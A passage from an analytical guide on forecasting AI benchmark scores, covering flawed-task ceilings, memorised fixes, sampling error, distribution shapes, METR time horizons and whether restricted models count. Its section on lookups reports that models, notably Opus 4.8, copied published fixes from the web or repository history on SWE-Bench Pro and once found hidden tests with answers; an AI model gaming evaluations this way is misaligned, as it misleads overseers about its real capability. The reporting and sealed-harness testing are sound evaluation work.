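and since p cannot be more than 1, q must be at least (S − (1 − f))/f. For Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Verified, that is (0.939 − 0.836)/0.164, or 63%. The same result is easy to see by counting tasks. Mythos Preview passed about 470 of the 500 tasks in an average trial, and only 418 are sound, so at least 52 of its passes came from the 82 flawed ones. If it failed even 2% of the sound tasks, q would have to be 73%.

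The minimum q depends heavily on the assumed f.

| Benchmark and score | Flawed share f | Simple ceiling | Minimum q |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 93.9% | 5% | 95.0% | 0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 93.9% | 10% | 90.0% | 39% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 93.9% | 16.4% | 83.6% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 80.3% | 24% | 76.0% | 18% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 80.3% | 30% | 70.0% | 34% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 80.3% | 34.1% | 65.9% | 42% |

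OpenAI described the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model, so a pass rate of 63% needs explaining, and the explanation affects the forecast. If models have memorised the fixes, their successors probably will too, and published scores can keep rising. If models look up the fixes during the test, testers can lower scores by blocking internet access. If f is too high, the ceiling is above 83.6%.

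### Memorised fixes

SWE-bench tasks come from public code, and the fixes have been online for years. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. To pass one of them, from Django, a solution must add a parameter called edit_only, which isn't explicitly specified in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1, and the model included it in its code.

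If all 31 tasks are among the 82, GPT-5.2's q was about 38%. A model that did equally well on the flawed tasks and solved every sound one would score 89.8%, still four points below Mythos Preview's score.

OpenAI then tested for memorisation across the whole benchmark. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce memorised details. GPT-5 had access to the original fix, so a separate judge model checked that its prompts didn't reveal too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one Django task when given only the task's ID. This is good evidence of memorisation, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recall, so the test gives no estimate of q.

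Anthropic also saw signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version, but concluded that memorisation does not explain Mythos Preview's improvement. A Claude-based auditor compared every patch with the original fix and estimated the probability that the model had memorised the fix. The auditor looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches would have worked, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler check looked for copied comments. Anthropic dropped a task if either check flagged any attempt by any of the models it compared, then recalculated the scores.

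At Anthropic's reference setting, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, narrowed by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, that lead was 13.1 points. Anthropic repeated the comparison at every level of strictness and found a substantial lead throughout, apart from noise when very few tasks remained.

OpenAI and Anthropic can both be right, because they were asking different questions. Anthropic wanted to know whether memorisation explains Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6. Estimating the ceiling requires knowing how Mythos Preview passed some 50 flawed tasks, which the filter can't show. If the filter removed 15% of SWE-bench Verified, or 75 tasks, and nearly all of them were flawed, Mythos Preview could score 94% on the remaining tasks without passing any flawed ones. The filter might also miss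 cases where a model has memorised only a name like edit_only and derives the rest of the solution.

One of Anthropic's own results suggests memorisation. As Anthropic loosened the filter and returned suspect tasks to the set, the scores of the two older models fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks that the older models could not solve.

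FrontierMath allows a more direct test of memorisation than SWE-bench Verified, which has no held-out set. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has had access to the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the first version, while Epoch AI has withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had memorised solutions, they should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20. In Tiers 1–3, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. Neither difference is statistically significant, so there is little sign of memorisation.

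### Fixes looked up during the test

A model that hasn't memorised a fix may be able to look it up. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, measured how often this happens on SWE-Bench Pro in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain). An AI auditor read all 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts without knowing which had passed. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out. In 57% of all attempts, it found the merged change or the corrected file on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the codebase's history, which came with the task and included the later fix. In one case, apparently from the same investigation, a model found a copy of the benchmark online with the hidden tests and the answers.

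Cursor then reran the benchmark in a sealed harness. It deleted the codebase's history before the model started and blocked internet access except to sites for installing software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than one point.

With f at 30%, Opus 4.8's minimum q falls from 57% in the open harness to 10% in the sealed one. With f at 24%, which excludes lenient tests, it falls to zero, because the sealed score of 73.0% is below the 75% to 77% ceiling that the audits then imply. Looking up fixes is therefore enough to explain why Opus 4.8 beat the simple ceiling on SWE-Bench Pro.

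Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix for about 55% of all tasks, but sealing the harness lowered its score by only 14 points, so it could presumably solve about three-quarters of those tasks on its own. A forecaster can't subtract a fixed 14 points from every published SWE-Bench Pro score, because the size of the effect varies. Jain found smaller gaps for GPT models, and more attempts to find the answer when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

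It is less clear whether lookups also helped Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Verified, because Cursor did not test that benchmark. On the multilingual version, Opus 4.8 scored 9.1 points lower in the sealed harness. Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified scores are less likely to be inflated by lookups, because its harness has no internet access and removes all history after the date of the issue report.

### Lenient tests, good guesses and overcounting

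Lenient tests explain part of the excess on SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI counted them as broken and they make up 4% to 9% of the benchmark. They can't explain the excess on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so it would have found few tests that were too easy to pass. Any lenient tests among the other 362 tasks would help a model pass those tasks, but the minimum q is already calculated as if the model passes all 362.

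Good guesses probably explain more. Programmers name things by convention, and a model that has read the whole codebase can often infer what the maintainers would call a new function. OpenAI concedes that some models might think of writing get_annotation. A task also entered the audit if o3 did not solve it consistently, so the 138 may include tasks that o3 solved in, say, 40 of 64 runs. Some of the 82 flawed tasks are therefore likely to be hard rather than impossible to pass, and a stronger model would pass them more often.

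It is hard to tell whether a model guessed a correct answer or remembered it. GPT-5 correctly answered an Omni-MATH question that asks for the smallest positive integer that does not appear in any problem at a particular competition. Ballon and colleagues point out that nobody could know the answer without the question sheets. GPT-5 may have seen them in training, or it may have made a lucky guess.

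The audit may also have counted too many tasks as flawed. In its review of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI was confident that between 5% and 10% of tasks were flawed, partly because every task comes from a change that the project's maintainers had accepted. That would put the simple ceiling between 90% and 95%. After scores ended 2025 at 80.9%, Epoch AI doubted that flaws had kept them near 80%. Mythos Preview's 93.9% a few months later supports that view, at least for scores that may include some memorised fixes. If f is 6% or less, Mythos Preview could have reached that score without passing any flawed tasks.

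More evidence for a low f comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review 31 patches for 27 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The automated tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues, or 3.7%. The sample is very small, and if the issues were selected at random, there would be about a 5% chance of finding one case or none even if the true share were 16.4%. METR's standard was also stricter than OpenAI's, because it counted a patch as valid only if the maintainer would merge it. A patch that fixed the bug but was untidy would not count, even if the tests had rejected it unfairly.

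Having six engineers review each task is a more thorough check than either of these, and OpenAI called its 59.4% a minimum. But the reviewers were looking for reasons why a model had failed, and they had to judge how much a good programmer could infer from an incomplete description. When engineers and AI agents made that judgement on the same 286 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, their totals differed by 49. A true f of around 10% on SWE-bench Verified seems more likely than either 5% or 16.4%, and memory and good guesses would account for the remaining excess.

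### Tasks that any model has solved

Another way to estimate the ceiling is to count the tasks that at least one model has solved in at least one run. This method needs no experts, but its estimate can be too low. By the end of 2025, models had between them solved 87% of SWE-bench Verified in Epoch AI's own tests. Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, although some of the difference may come from Anthropic's different harness. The estimate was also too low for FrontierMath Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, models had between them solved 17 of the 48 problems by January 2026, or 35%. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38% on its own.

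The count of problems solved at least once is better read as a forecast of what the next few models will do reliably. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reads it this way for Tiers 1–3. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, from 5.4 points for the first to 1.5 for the fifth, which suggested a limit of just under 50%. Across all runs, the models together had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI estimated that more runs of the same models would raise this to 70% at most.

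To explain the other 30%, Epoch AI allowed 10% for errors, although it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, and concluded that the remaining 20% were too hard for current models. The later audit found errors in 43% of Tiers 1–3, so many of the problems that had seemed too hard probably contained errors. Counting solved tasks does not show whether an unsolved problem is flawed or too hard, so it is a poor substitute for an audit.

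Models had solved 57% of the problems by October 2025, and the audit later found that the same share was sound. This match does not show that models had solved every sound problem by then, since Claude Fable 5, a much newer model, still failed 13% of the corrected set in June 2026.

### Rescaling, and what a correction does to an open forecast

If the error rate f is known, a forecaster can divide each score by 1 − f before taking logits, so that the highest attainable score becomes 100%. Epoch AI does this for the benchmarks in its Capabilities Index, using error rates of 43% for Tiers 1–3 of the old FrontierMath and 40% for Tier 4. For example, a score of 45.6% on the old Tiers 1–3 becomes 80%.

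The choice of ceiling has a modest effect on a short projection unless scores are already close to the ceiling. On SWE-bench Verified, extending the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% by another six months gives 85.7% with a ceiling of 100%, 85.3% with 95%, and 84.7% with 90%. With the audit's ceiling of 83.6%, the projection is 82.8%.

Dividing a score by 1 − f, where f is the share of faulty problems, assumes that q, the model's pass rate on those problems, is zero. If q is above zero, the rescaled score is too high. Mythos Preview's 93.9% divided by 0.836 is 112%, which is impossible, but less extreme errors are easy to miss. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a score of 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, from before the correction. Dividing by 0.57 gives 92%, but the top score on the corrected Tiers 1–3 in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) is 87%, for Fable 5. GPT-5.5 Pro may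 have received credit for some of the faulty problems. If it passed 10% of them, its pass rate on the sound ones was 84%. The corrected problems might also be harder than those that were sound from the start.

A corrected version of a benchmark can make a once-reasonable forecast inaccurate. Suppose that in May 2026 a forecaster predicted a median score of 52% on the old Tiers 1–3, with a 10th percentile of 48% and a 90th percentile of 56%. If the question resolves on the corrected version, dividing by 0.57 turns these into 91%, 84% and 98%. The range becomes 1.75 times as wide because each point on the old version corresponds to 1.75 points among the sound problems. The forecaster should then lower all three figures somewhat to allow for credit that models received on faulty problems. The predicted order of the models can stay the same, since Epoch AI found similar rankings on both versions.

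Small corrections can matter too, especially on small benchmarks. On 23 January 2026, Epoch AI fixed a grading error in one Tier 4 problem and a wording error in another, then adjusted the scores of models it had already tested. Each problem was worth 2.1 points. GPT-5.2 Pro solved both corrected problems, so its score could have risen by up to 4.2 points about six weeks after its release. Forecasters with an open question on such a benchmark should allow for the frontier score to change without a new model.

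### Stating the ceiling as a range

None of these methods gives a single number that a forecaster should trust. A range is more honest, and it can be built from a low and a high estimate of two quantities. One is f, counting only flaws that fail correct solutions. The other is g, the share of flawed tasks that a fully capable model would pass by sensible inference, without memorised answers or lucky guesses. The effective ceiling is then

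1 − f(1 − g).

The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect every estimate of f and remove lenient tests from the count. For SWE-bench Verified the range is 5% to 16.4%. For SWE-Bench Pro it is roughly 23% to 34%, if some of the tasks that OpenAI's filter passed are also flawed.

2. Raise the upper estimate of f if the only audit was a quick sample or dates from a time when models could solve few of the tasks. FrontierMath's 5% needed this treatment. For a benchmark with no audit at all, an upper estimate of 30% or 40% is reasonable.

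3. Choose a range for g. Zero to one half is a fair starting point for coding tasks, where conventions help. For mathematics problems with a wrong answer key it should be close to zero, because sound reasoning leads to a different answer. With these values the effective ceiling runs from 83.6% to 97.5% on SWE-bench Verified and from 66% to 88.5% on SWE-Bench Pro.

4. Check the range against scores from tests in which the model could not look up the answers. Opus 4.8's 73.0% in Cursor's sealed harness rules out most of the range below 73% on SWE-Bench Pro, apart from whatever the model had memorised. On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview's 93.9% makes the lower half of the range less likely, but does not rule it out.

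5. Give the result as a median with 10th and 90th percentiles. For SWE-bench Verified, 87%, 92% and 97% would be a reasonable reading of the evidence. For SWE-Bench Pro, it might be 74%, 79% and 87%.

These figures estimate what a capable model could score honestly, but most forecasting questions are about published scores, which leaderboards usually accept even if the model had memorised some of the fixes. The forecaster should therefore make a separate estimate of the highest score that could be published, using a q that accounts for memorisation and, if the resolution source's harness allows them, lookups. On SWE-bench Verified, this limit is at least the 93.9% already published, and it would be at least 98% if models came to pass 90% of the flawed tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, it depends mainly on the harness, since the same model scored 87.1% with internet access and 73.0% without it.

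## Shaping the upper end of the distribution near the ceiling

After projecting a score and estimating a ceiling, a forecaster has to combine them into one distribution. Equal margins on either side of the projection don't work near the ceiling, because it limits how far the score can rise above the projection but not how far it can fall below. A short simulation in a spreadsheet solves this problem.

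1. Draw a ceiling c at random from its estimated range.
2. Divide the past scores by c, convert them to logits and extend the line to the forecast date. Call the result m.
3. Draw a value x from a normal distribution centred on m, with a standard deviation equal to the usual scatter around the trend in logits.
4. Calculate c·σ(x), the score the model should get on average.
5. Add sampling noise. On a benchmark with n tasks, about c·n are passable, so draw the number of passes from a binomial distribution with c·n tasks and a pass rate of σ(x), then divide by n.
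6. Repeat all this 10,000 times and sort the results. The 1,000th, 5,000th and 9,000th are the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile.

The refit in step 2 is easy to forget. The six-month projection of 85.7% for SWE-bench Verified assumes a ceiling of 100%. Refitting with a ceiling of 83.6% lowers the projection to 82.8%. Multiplying 85.7% by 83.6% instead would give 71.7%, well below a score that models had already reached.

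The two SWE-bench Verified scores can't identify the ceiling, because for any ceiling above 80.9%, an S-shaped curve can pass exactly through both. More data is only of limited help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that when the data cover only the left side of a logistic curve, small differences in the data can lead to wildly different estimates of its upper limit.

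The range for c therefore has to come from evidence about the tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) sets ceilings for two cybersecurity benchmarks. On CyberGym, where a model has to crash a program by using a known weakness, about 5% of the descriptions were too vague, so Epoch AI set the ceiling at 95%. On ExploitGym, which asks for a working attack, the benchmark's creators estimated that 60% to 70% of the weaknesses allowed one, and Epoch AI used 65%. It then tried other values and found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results. A single ceiling is enough if varying it barely changes the forecast, but this is rarely the case for forecasts close to the ceiling.

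### Why the distribution leans left

Suppose the ceiling on SWE-bench Verified is 95%, which makes the six-month projection 85.3%. A model 0.45 logits above the trend scores 88.6%, about three points more than projected, while one 0.45 logits below it scores 80.7%, nearly five points less.

The 10th percentile is further from the median than the 90th is, and the difference grows as the projection approaches the ceiling. Of the 475 passable tasks, a model on the trend passes about 427 and fails 48. A better model can gain only some of those 48, which are the hardest tasks, while a worse model can lose any of the 427.

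### The forecast for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026

OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. Someone forecasting the best score for that August could have treated the audit's 83.6% as a fixed ceiling, ignored flawed tasks and set the ceiling at 100%, or spread probability over several ceilings.

A reasonable mixture at the time would have put 20% probability on a ceiling of 83.6%, 30% on 90%, 30% on 95% and 20% on 100%. Epoch AI's estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed supports the two middle values. A model would also score about 90% if it solved every sound task and matched GPT-5.2 on the flawed ones. The 100% ceiling allows for models that have memorised nearly all the remaining fixes. The table shows the results with a scatter of 0.45 logits, about the figure in *The Price of Intelligence*.

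| Ceiling | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of more than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 83.6% | 82.0% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 0% |
| Fixed at 100% | 76.9% | 85.7% | 91.7% | 20% |
| Mixture | 79.9% | 83.9% | 88.9% | 6% |

In April, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview. The forecast with a ceiling of 83.6% had an 80% interval only 1.4 points wide, and it missed by more than ten points. The interval was narrow because the projection was 99% of the way to the assumed ceiling, where even a large error in logits hardly changes the score. A fixed ceiling also leaves uncertainty about the audit out of the interval, which makes the forecast look more certain than it should.

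The mixture is only slightly better, giving a 6% chance to a score above 90% and about 0.5% to a score of 93.9% or more. Moving the weight on the 83.6% ceiling to a 100% ceiling would raise the chance of a score above 90% to about 10%. The remaining error comes from the pace of improvement. With a ceiling of 100%, Mythos Preview scored 1.29 logits above the previous high of 80.9%, while the top score had risen only 0.35 logits in the preceding six months.

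A forecaster can allow for such jumps in step 3. If the next leading model has a 15% chance of scoring one logit above the trend, in addition to the usual scatter, the mixture's probability of a score above 90% rises to 11%, and its probability of a score of at least 93.9% rises to 2%. The one-logit figure partly reflects hindsight, but some allowance was reasonable in February because reasoning models had already produced one jump in general ability.

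The mixture is skewed slightly to the right, even though every forecast with a single ceiling is skewed to the left. Its lower ceilings pull the median down to 83.9%, while its higher ceilings stretch the upper tail. This tends to happen when the latest score is close to one of the candidate ceilings. For a question about the frontier score, the forecaster should also raise the 13% of results below 80.9% to 80.9%, which then becomes the 10th percentile.

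### Three shapes compared

Some forecasters prefer a standard curve to a simulation. A truncated normal distribution is a bell curve with everything above the ceiling cut off and the rest scaled up so that the total probability is still 1. A beta distribution, which Cai and colleagues used for benchmark scores, lies between 0 and 1 and can be skewed in either direction. A scaled logit-normal distribution matches the simulation's output for one fixed ceiling, before sampling noise is added.

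The table compares them for a ceiling of 95% and a median of about 90%, with each one's spread chosen to put the 10th percentile near 84.5%.

| Shape | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of more than 94% | Chance of more than 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated normal | 89.5% | 93.4% | 6% | 0% |
| Beta, not rescaled | 90.5% | 94.9% | 17% | 10% |
| Scaled logit-normal | 90.0% | 92.7% | 0.4% | 0% |

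The truncated normal drops abruptly to zero at the ceiling. In this example, a score of 94.9% is almost half as likely as one of 90%, but a score of 95.1% is impossible. Nothing about benchmarks suggests such a sudden drop. When the ceiling is at least three standard deviations above the median, though, truncation hardly matters and a normal distribution is fine.

The ordinary beta distribution gives a 10% chance to scores above the ceiling. Multiplying every value by 0.95 removes that chance. A beta distribution with mean μ and precision φ also peaks at its upper limit whenever φ(1 − μ) is less than 1, as with a mean of 95% and a φ of 15.

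The scaled logit-normal is usually the best choice because it follows directly from a projection in logits. Its percentiles are also easy to calculate by applying the sigmoid function to the percentiles of the normal distribution and multiplying by c. METR (2026) tried a similar curve when testing the assumptions behind its estimates, multiplying a sigmoid by 0.995 because models occasionally fail even trivial tasks. However, the scaled logit-normal gives almost no probability to the last percentage point below the ceiling. A forecaster who is unsure of the ceiling avoids this problem by averaging over several possible values.

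### Sampling error

If a model has the same chance p of passing each of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is 1.3 points for a score of 90% on 500 tasks. For a model with an expected score of 88% on Epoch AI's 41 private FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, it is 5.1 points, or about two problems. If two equally good models have independent results, there is roughly a 30% chance that the second will solve at least two fewer problems than the first.

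The formula overstates how much one model's score varies between runs, because the model passes or fails most tasks consistently. In METR's example, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance on each of the remaining tasks was 50%, its score would vary only 58% as much as the formula implies. But before anyone has tested a model, the forecaster doesn't know which tasks it will pass or fail consistently, so the full formula is the right one for a forecast.

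For the same reason, averaging several runs helps less than it seems to. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, treat a model's repeated attempts at one task as correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the standard error of an average over R runs is

√(p(1 − p)/n · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/R)).

If attempts are independent, averaging five runs would cut the 1.3-point error on SWE-bench Verified to 0.6 points. If the correlation between attempts (ρ) is 0.1, as in one of METR's alternative models, the error would be 0.7 points. GPT-5's pattern of thirds implies a ρ of about two-thirds, which would leave an error of 1.1 points.

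If the scatter in step 3 comes from published scores, it may already include some sampling noise. Counting that noise twice has little effect on a large benchmark, where adding 1.3 points in quadrature raises a spread of 4 points to 4.2. The effect is larger on Tier 4, where adding 5.1 points raises the same spread to 6.5.

### Why a newer flagship can score lower

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026 but scored lower than two earlier Claude models on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. The newsletter thezvi lists ProgramBench scores of 85.6% for Fable 5.2, 87.6% for Fable 5.1 and 91.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model. On PhysicianBench, Fable 5.2 scored 64%, compared with 68% for the best earlier Claude model. In its model card, Anthropic attributed this drop to noise.

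As scores approach the ceiling, the expected gain from a better model shrinks faster than the sampling error. At a score of p, the gain in points is proportional to p(1 − p), and the sampling error is proportional to its square root. On a 500-task benchmark, an improvement of 0.35 logits adds 8.7 points at a score of 50%, about four times the sampling error. At 90% it adds 2.7 points, twice the error, and at 97% it adds 0.9 points, hardly more than the error of 0.8. Flawed tasks reduce the gain further because they leave fewer passable tasks for a better model to solve.

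Comparing a new model with the previous best also makes a fall in score more likely. The previous best is the highest of several noisy scores, so luck probably raised it. If three equally good models each have an expected score of 90% on 500 tasks, the best will score about 91.1% on average. A fourth model of the same quality has about a one in four chance of beating it.

Noise alone may not explain the ProgramBench result. If each task is scored as pass or fail, a gap of 5.6 points is about two standard errors with 260 tasks, and more with a larger set. Models also differ in their strengths. Opus 5.5 kept a small lead on several other tests, while Fable 5.2 led on Terminal-Bench-Science by 74.6% to 58.7%.

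A forecast for a developer's next flagship should therefore allow a real chance that it scores below its predecessor. On ProgramBench, a forecaster who treated Opus 5.5's 91.2% as the minimum for Fable 5.2 would have set that minimum more than five points too high. A forecast for the frontier score doesn't need to allow for a drop, because a lower score leaves the record unchanged, as it did here at 91.2%.

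### Measures with no fixed maximum

METR's time horizon has no ceiling of its own. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes half the time. METR's standard model for the chance of success on a task of length t is

σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where h is the time horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Nothing in the formula stops h from reaching a month or a year. But METR has to estimate it from a limited set of tasks, and the estimate loses precision as models start to pass the longest ones.

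The suite that METR used until mid-2026 had 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) reported that 31 of them took eight hours or more, and that it had measured human times for only five of those, while the rest were estimates. Increasing the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 cut the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

Long tasks matter because strong models still differ on them. If β is 0.8 and all 31 long tasks take 16 hours, a model with a 32-hour time horizon should pass 64% of them, and one with a 64-hour horizon should pass 75%. Both models would pass nearly all tasks that take a few minutes. With 31 long tasks, however, the sampling error is about eight percentage points, so the results barely distinguish the two horizons. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

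Small choices in the analysis also start to matter. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. When it left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few machine-learning tasks. When it instead counted every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the estimate fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. Without those failures, the fitted curve could drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

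The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always take the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were similarly difficult for AI models, so going from 3 to 30 minutes took much less progress than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This matters little for current models, which are well past that range.

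A forecaster can model such a measure using the logarithm of the horizon, with measurement error added on that scale. METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. If these are 95% intervals, measurement error alone gives a model with a true horizon of 12 hours an 80% range from about 7.6 to 19 hours. Uncertainty in the trend widens this range further. Above the suite's reliable range, the forecaster should also widen the upper side and check whether METR will publish a number.

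Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the same tasks still have plenty of headroom if the required success rate is 80% or 95% instead of 50%. That is true, since with a β of 0.8, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of only 2.8 hours. METR has many more tasks around that length. But reasonable ways of fitting the curve changed Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by a factor of two, compared with 1.5 for its 50% horizon. METR says that results at 99% would depend heavily on broken tasks, and that it would need many more tasks to measure them.

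Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. When METR changes its tasks, forecasters should check models that it tested on both sets before joining the old and new estimates into one trend.

### When to move to a harder benchmark

If the expected gain over the forecast period is smaller than the sampling error, the result will depend more on luck than on progress. At a pace of 0.35 logits in six months, a score of 88% on Tier 4 would rise by 3.2 points, less than the sampling error of 5.1 points. Tier 4 would therefore already be a poor target, even with 12 points left. A 500-task benchmark at 88% would have an error of 1.5 points and could still show the gain.

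Doubt about the ceiling, c, is another reason to move. If changing c within its plausible range shifts the forecast more than a year of progress would, the forecast depends mostly on assumptions about flawed tasks and memorised answers.

Saturated benchmarks can hide large differences between models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked about equally good at cyberattacks in early comparisons, partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because scores on many of the tests were near the maximum. Harder benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, then separated them. On Epoch AI's combined cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

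The replacement benchmark may not last long. The Center for AI Safety moved its dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in February 2026 but no longer recommended by July. For a question with a deadline a year away, a benchmark with a best score of about 20% is safer than one at 60%. Even so, a score starting at 20% would reach 33% by the deadline at SWE-bench Verified's recent pace, but 92% at SWE-Bench Pro's.

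A forecaster can't change the benchmark in a question that is already open, but results on a harder benchmark are still useful because they show which developer is ahead and whether a new model has jumped above the trend. The forecaster can then raise or lower m in step 2 and leave the range for the ceiling unchanged.

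## Deciding whether restricted and unreleased models count

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview with a score of 77.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, 20 points above OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It offered the model only to partner organisations that maintain important software. The public could not use anything as strong until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a score of 80.3%. The frontier score therefore passed 75% on 7 April if restricted models count, or 63 days later if they don't.

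### Three eligibility rules

The broadest rule counts any model with a published score. It comes closest to measuring what is technically possible, so it suits governments. It also suits anyone forecasting when AI will speed up AI research, because developers can use a model internally whether or not they sell it. Even under this rule, published scores lag behind the technology. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company's staff had an early version from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The rule also relies heavily on developers' own numbers, because outsiders often can't repeat the test.

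A middle rule counts a model once some outside users have it. This suits a question about cyber defence, where access for a few hundred organisations could matter a lot. The question's writer has to define "user", because the evaluators METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, and many other models go to a few companies weeks before release. The group with access can also grow. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records an expansion to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, followed by programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for access.

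The narrowest rule counts only generally available models. It suits a company deciding what to buy or an economist studying how AI affects jobs. Scores counted under this rule are also the easiest to check, because anyone who can pay for the model can rerun the benchmark.

The table shows the frontier score on SWE-Bench Pro under each rule in 2026, using scores that developers reported.

| Date | Any published score | Some outside users | Generally available |
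|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 57.7% (GPT-5.4) | 57.7% (GPT-5.4) | 57.7% (GPT-5.4) |
| 30 April | 77.8% (Mythos Preview) | 77.8% (Mythos Preview) | 64.3% (Opus 4.7) |
| 31 May | 77.8% (Mythos Preview) | 77.8% (Mythos Preview) | 69.2% (Opus 4.8) |
| 30 June | 80.3% (Mythos 5, Fable 5) | 80.3% (Mythos 5) | 80.3% (Fable 5) |

Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* gives release dates of 16 April for Opus 4.7 and 28 May for Opus 4.8. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 4.8 With Gains in Coding and Honesty* (2026) gives the 69.2% for Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* gives the 80.3% for Fable 5. The figure for Opus 4.7 has a weaker source, a social media post collected in Backlist's *Claude Opus 4.8 scores 58% on DeepSWE Bench, Pass@1*. A table by R&D World (2026), drawn from the system cards, lists Fable 5 at 80.0% and Mythos 5 at 80.3%,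 a difference too small to affect any dates here.

The first two rules agree throughout because Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview on the day it published the scores. In other cases, the rules can differ widely. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and its FrontierMath score months before releasing the model. AI Digest put that score at about 24% for its survey, while the best score by any other model was 2%.

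The effect of the rule on a crossing date depends on the threshold. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.7 passed 60% nine days after Mythos Preview did. At 65% the delay was 51 days, until the release of Opus 4.8, and at 70% and 75% it was 63 days. At 80% there was no delay, because Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 together. The choice of rule would also move the answer to Metaculus' question about 90% on SWE-bench Verified by 63 days, since Mythos Preview scored 93.9% and Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%.

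A restricted model is useful evidence for a forecast even when its own score doesn't count. In April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer models as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. Someone forecasting the best score from a generally available model at the end of 2026 could assume that such a model will probably match Mythos Preview's 77.8% by then, and focus on estimating how long the wait will be.

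### How far ahead of trend Mythos Preview was

A forecaster who counts restricted models needs to know how much better they tend to be than public models. Published estimates for Mythos Preview range from less than one month to ten months ahead of trend.

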